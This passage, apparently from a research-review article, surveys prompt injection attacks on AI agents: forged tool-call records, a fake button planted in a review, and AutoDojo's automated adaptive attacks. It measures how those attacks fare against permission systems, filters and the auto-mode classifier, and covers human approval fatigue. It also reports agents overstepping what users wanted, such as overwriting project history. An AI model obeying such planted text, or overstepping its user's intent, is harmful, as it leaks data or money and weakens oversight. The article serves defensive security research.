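- **A false record of work.** Someone proposes a malicious change to a project, with a description that imitates the result of a tool call showing harmless code. The agent concludes that it has already fetched the change, approves the harmless version and merges the malicious one. The same three coding agents were vulnerable.

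The web agents' page readers already removed invisible content before the model read a page. That didn't help, because the false button was in the visible text of a review.

The attacker has to know how the agent lays out its data, and can often find out by reading a tool's code or running the product. The format of tool calls may exist only on a company's servers, but Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team had got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to output it.

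### Why a rough imitation works

Conventional programs have a reliable defence against this kind of forgery. Many tools return data in JSON, a format that puts each piece of text between quotation marks. If an email contains a quotation mark, the tool puts a backslash in front of it. A parser, which reads the data by fixed rules, then treats that mark as an ordinary character, so the email can't end its own field and begin another.

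A language model has no such rule. It has learned from many examples what records usually look like, so text laid out like a record can affect its predictions as a real one does, even if the punctuation is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2. Forged JSON records fooled it in 41.8% of cases when their quotation marks had backslashes, 43.3% when they had curly quotation marks, and 38.8% when they had dollar signs instead.

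The layout mattered more. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged records succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases when complete and 11.8–20.0% when incomplete. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a passage's style can override the marker around it. On web pages, where the agents did not alter the brackets in outside text, exact imitations succeeded in between a third and all of the cases. Inexact ones succeeded less often there, in 20–53% of cases for GPT-5.2.

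Since so many symbols can serve as false separators, a cleaner has to strip all of them. Choi and colleagues tried this, and the attack success rate fell to at most 3.0% for JSON and 26.7% for web pages. But web addresses and file paths contain the same symbols, and the models' accuracy on legitimate questions also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72% for JSON and from at least 98% to 67–81% for web pages.

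### Other defences and the vendors' response

Choi and colleagues then ran 108 forgeries in AgentDojo against an agent based on GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, 49.1% of them succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections. A model can therefore resist the attacks its developers trained it against and still act on a forged record.

| Defence | How it works | Forgeries that succeeded |
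|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model compares the agent's actions with the user's task | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to the name of each field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted text from the model that plans | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal policies | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
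| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict policies | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 forgeries, because they contain nothing that resembles an order. CaMeL's dual-model design stopped many but not all of them, since the quarantined model can read a forged record and return the wrong value. Choi and colleagues attribute the poor result with normal policies partly to a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from such values, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. Strict policies stopped every forgery, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of honest tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence and 83.3% with random tags.

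Asking the user did not solve the problem either. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking, but didn't say which element it would click or why. The coding agents asked before running a command or merging a change, but the reasoning they displayed treated the forged comment or tool result as genuine, so even a careful reader would have found a sensible case for approval. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 forgeries to a person and identified the forged data as the reason in only one. To catch the others, the reviewer would have had to check the original page or code, which was the work they had given to the agent.

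Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to all four developers before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Nanobrowser had not replied. Choi later told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any fix, released or planned. The Hacker News also reports that there is no public report of criminals using the attack. Choi writes in a post, *Agent Data Injection*, that the false button still works with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The post gives no success rate, so it can't show whether newer models resist the attack more often.

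### Identifiers chosen after the attack

The false button failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers while it runs, whereas the three vulnerable agents numbered them in order. The attacker normally has the advantage of moving last, but here he has to write his review before the software picks the identifier he needs. A six-character identifier made of lowercase letters and digits would have about 2.2 billion possible values, and a failed attempt doesn't help him guess the next one.

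The protection covers only attacks that need a particular identifier. Most of the forgeries that succeeded despite random tags in AgentDojo added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history. When the user asked for the total, the agent included the false item even though its tag was wrong.

Software can also check important facts without relying on the model's interpretation of the text. Lim and colleagues' program takes senders' addresses and payees' account numbers from the tools' own data fields before anything is turned into text for the model. An address that appears only in the body of an email does not count as a trusted recipient, however well the attacker imitates a sender line. But this lookup would not expose the false button, because the number in the review belongs to a real button. It also does not protect a user from false information sent to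 a legitimate recipient, which Lim and colleagues exclude from their guarantee.

Their cleaner can help this check. When the software refuses a payment or message, a second model can overrule it. Without the cleaner, the second model approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With the cleaner on, it couldn't approve the transfer, because the attacker's account number was in the deleted text and the software doesn't let the second model approve anything that appears there.

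A defender who relies on stripping has to cover every route. Text can be hidden in different ways in a PDF, a web page and a calendar invitation, so each format needs its own rules, and the attacker can use whichever one the developer forgot. Reducing documents to values avoids this problem because the same short list of permitted answers applies to every format. It is a good choice for sorting invoices or finding a meeting time.

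Cleaning can't help when a user tells the agent to deal with whatever Anna asked for in her message. Software can confirm that the message came from Anna's address, and a cleaner can remove anything hidden in it. But the agent must still read the message and act on it, and if someone has taken over Anna's account, the cleaned message will contain that person's request.

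## Do limits on tools hold against attack, and what do they cost?

A rule on tool calls limits what the agent does, so it works even when an injection goes undetected. If the mail assistant's software blocks messages to strangers, an attacker can't get the tax return emailed to their own address, however many emails they plant. In the formula for repeated tries, p is zero for that action, but not for other ways of leaking the file. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, or get the rules changed.

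### How Progent checks a tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a permission system that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. In words, a rule for the mail assistant might be:

> Allow the mail tool to send a message if every recipient is in the user's address book and the message has no attachment.

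When the agent tries to call a tool, the software first checks for a rule that forbids the call, then for one that allows it. If it finds neither, it blocks the call and returns an error so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. An attempt to mail the tax return to the attacker fails both conditions, because the address is a stranger's and the file is an attachment. This check doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

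Different requests need different tools, and few people would write new rules for each request. A language model therefore writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. If the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the model can leave out the tool for sending mail. The model then proposes changes to the rules as the agent gathers more information, but by then it is reading untrusted text, and an injection could lead it to propose a dangerous permission.

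Progent therefore separates changes that add permissions from changes that only remove them. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for a call that breaks this condition. If one exists, the change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

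The solver can show that a change adds a permission, but not whether the user's task needs that permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues approved every added permission automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore couldn't stop a harmful addition, and the protection came from the rules GPT-4o wrote. The first set of rules alone, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any untrusted text, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

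### A hand-made attack on Progent

Those results come from static attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers had validated every defence of this kind only on static tests, the method that had earlier made detectors look strong. The paper later softens this claim. Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks on the model that updates the rules, and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. No one had yet independently tested several of these defences against the same adaptive attacks.

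Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every injection in its setting, and ran the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add a permission for it.

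| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one template by hand and did not refine it with an automated search. They also did not try an attack that needs only permitted actions.

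The zeros for office work lower all three means. Those tasks mostly required the small model to read and report, and it did not follow the injected instructions even without a defence. For banking and Slack alone, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle.

### Ten defences against AutoDojo

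*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the adaptive attacker and ran it against ten defences in three classes. Two change the prompt, one by spotlighting and the other by adding a reminder not to obey instructions in tool results. Four filter the text. Three of these are detectors that delete any sentence they flag, and the fourth, DataFilter, is a model that removes injected instructions. The remaining four, Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT and ROPE, are system-level defences. DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content instead of from the user.

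AutoDojo starts with a ranked list of known attacks and improves on it in rounds:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the list, works out why some texts did better than others, guesses what kind of defence is active and recommends a change.
2. The same model writes one new text on that basis.
3. The program plants the text where several different user requests will lead the agent to read it, and counts how many times the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
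4. The text joins the list with its score.

AutoDojo returns the best new text after six rounds. The attacker sees only the number of successes and doesn't know the defence or the user's request. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program much more to work with, including 800 queries and the detector scores.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

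| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
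| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack, but AutoDojo got past it in 28.0% of cases overall and 56.3% of banking cases. In one successful banking attack, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static attack added a block of instructions to the bill, and PIGuard deleted most of it. AutoDojo wrote the attack as part of the bill, with the attacker's account as the payee and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard let this through, and the agent paid the attacker.

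These results weaken the objection that adaptive attacks work only with unrealistic feedback. When Ma and colleagues gave the optimiser PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimiser focused on getting past the filter, and its texts became less effective at influencing the agent.

The system-level defences held up better. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled, which Ma and colleagues link to its use of a model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task. The rates for the other three did not rise. AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack because it was not allowed to return an existing text, whereas a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better. Against Progent, the static attack worked better, with a success rate of 8.2%.

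Six rounds is also a small budget. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a different supporting model from the one in the final test. An attacker who practised on the exact system might do better. Ma is the lead developer of ROPE, so its good results need independent confirmation.

### Harm through permitted actions

The address-book rule would not have stopped the forged resignation letter, because a user's chief executive is probably in her address book. Sending it also required no attachment, new tool or change to the rules.

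*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that need a tool the user's task doesn't require from attacks that only change the arguments of a tool it does. Limiting the set of tools works only against the first kind. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the rules have to allow a payment, and a condition on the payee's account helps little when the account number comes from the bill itself. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Some of the forged facts that Choi and colleagues tested got past Progent too.

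A series of permitted calls can also produce a forbidden result. Suppose the mail assistant may copy files into shared folders and invite people to them. Both are ordinary office tasks, but if the assistant copies the tax return into a folder and then invites a stranger, it gives the document away without sending it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A checker that examines each call separately would need a record of the earlier calls to detect the problem with the invitation.

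He and colleagues propose AttriGuard, a defence that tests whether outside text caused an agent's tool call. It runs each step a second time with the outside text rewritten to weaken its influence, for example by turning "You should send the report" into a statement that the text recommends sending it. If the agent no longer makes a comparable call, AttriGuard blocks the original. No static attack on AgentDojo succeeded. An adaptive search with 200 queries per case succeeded in 6.6% of 61 sampled cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 82% against MELON, which also compares two runs. But these results are evidence about a model's behaviour, and He and colleagues do not claim a guarantee.

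### When the email decides what to do

An instruction such as "do what this email asks" is the hardest case for any rule, because the action depends on outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user had left open. In some tasks, the user specifies everything, such as a change to a stated address. In others, the user specifies the action but not the details, such as paying the bill in a file. In the vaguest, even the action comes from outside text, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

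| What the user left open | No defence, static attack | PIGuard, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 17.3% |
| The details | 63.9% | 31.1% |
| The action | 87.5% | 54.2% |

These figures are for GPT-4o-mini, and the last row covers only four user tasks and 24 attack cases. A second benchmark, AgentDyn, showed the same pattern for software projects and shopping. It did not show it for everyday errands, where the agent followed similar steps however precise the request was.

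Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at 11% or lower for all three kinds of request with the three models that Ma and colleagues discuss in most detail. With another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, AutoDojo beat Progent in five of the 24 cases where the user had left the action open. Ma and colleagues say the rates are generally low because Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading tools for such requests. This stops an attacker from sending or paying anything, but it would also stop the agent from doing most of the tasks a to-do list might contain.

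Shi and colleagues use a request of this kind to explain Progent. A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow the agent only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post messages, and someone has to approve this. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model proposes permission for that too, the solver detects the addition and asks for approval again. Both requests come from text the agent has read and both add permissions, so only someone who knows what Alice was entitled to ask for can tell them apart.

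The mail assistant has the same difficulty with Anna's message. The user can reduce it by deciding beforehand that the assistant may send Anna anything in the project folder, at her usual address, and nothing else. An attacker who only imitates Anna then gets nothing useful, but the assistant still can't pay a bill or move a meeting for her.

The tests by He and colleagues exclude requests that fully delegate an action to untrusted text, such as a to-do list, because an attacker who can edit the list can add an item. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for defences outside the model, since nobody has a principled account of which ones a developer can make secure.

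### Tasks lost to the rules

On AgentDojo, strict rules did not always reduce task completion more than detectors did. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent, which enforces strict rules, lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.5 percentage points. The detector PIGuard lowered it by 22.8 points and let more attacks through. CaMeL, which also enforces strict rules, blocked every attack but lowered task completion by 40.4 points.

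The comparison changes on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks are more open-ended.

| Defence, with GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed | AutoDojo success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| DataFilter | 41.7% | 36.6% |
| PIGuard | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.9% |

With Progent, the agent completed only four of the 60 tasks, yet about one attack in eight still succeeded. The rules blocked actions the user's tasks needed while allowing some that the attacks needed, which can happen when a model has to predict what an unfamiliar task requires. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each setting.

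The drop in completed tasks also depends on the model. In the trial by Narisetty and colleagues, the small Qwen model completed 45.2% of tasks under attack without a defence and 27.1% with Progent, a much larger drop than GPT-4o-mini's on AgentDojo. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks Gemini 2.5 Flash completed from 57.6% to 38.0%, while IPIGuard, which also plans ahead but lets the agent use reading tools freely, raised it to 73.9%. Without a plan, Gemini had often stopped to ask the user for the current time. However, the freedom IPIGuard allows let 3.4% of attacks succeed on average.

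A company should also weigh the added protection against the lost work. With no defence added, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Progent and CaMeL each reduced that to 0.5%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 63.2% with Progent and to 40.4% with CaMeL. The extra protection is hardly worth the lost work when an agent is writing a summary, but it might be when the agent is making bank payments, especially as six rounds of AutoDojo don't show what a more persistent attacker could do.

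Users also wait longer. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of about 11 seconds per task without a defence, 32 seconds with AttriGuard and 165 seconds with CaMeL. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in the trial by Narisetty and colleagues, because a model writes the rules and reviews them after tool calls.

### How carefully people approve actions

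Developers often avoid these losses by letting the agent ask its user when a rule would block an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that they rely heavily on such requests, often with a second language model as the only alternative. The user's approval allows the action, so asking protects her only if she refuses the dangerous requests.

Claude Code asks users to approve many commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people fail to check.

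An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding task, the text of one prompt changed to an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less about damage than an owner would. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product.

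Other researchers have found people to be more cautious, but not enough to rely on. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants who judged actions case by case approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. In the initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, although that group had only 16 people.

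Users also turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43% of active command-line users have a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive as allowing every command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

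Security researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Fewer prompts should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it ran commands in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access. In AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. But about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before much fatigue could have built up.

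### Approval by a classifier

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, and Anthropic made it the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' reviews would have stopped only six more, raising the total to 943, or 89.6%. A careful reviewer could add more, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

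The classifier is a language model, so it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not. To protect it from injection, Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Tool results and the agent's explanations are left out, so that instructions planted in an email can't reach the classifier directly and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to sway the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

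In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

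Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested three Claude models in 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts per scenario against each. No attempt succeeded in auto mode, but only about two of 2,160 (0.09%) had succeeded without it, so the test can't measure how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI's equivalent had a clearer effect, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so neither company's reviewer faced an attacker who adapted to it.

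Keeping tool results from the classifier also means it can't check what an email asked for. If the user tells the agent to deal with Anna's request, the classifier sees that instruction and a call that sends Anna a file, but not her email. It has to either treat the vague instruction as consent, which would also allow sending a file that only an attacker wanted sent, or block the call and leave the user to read the email.
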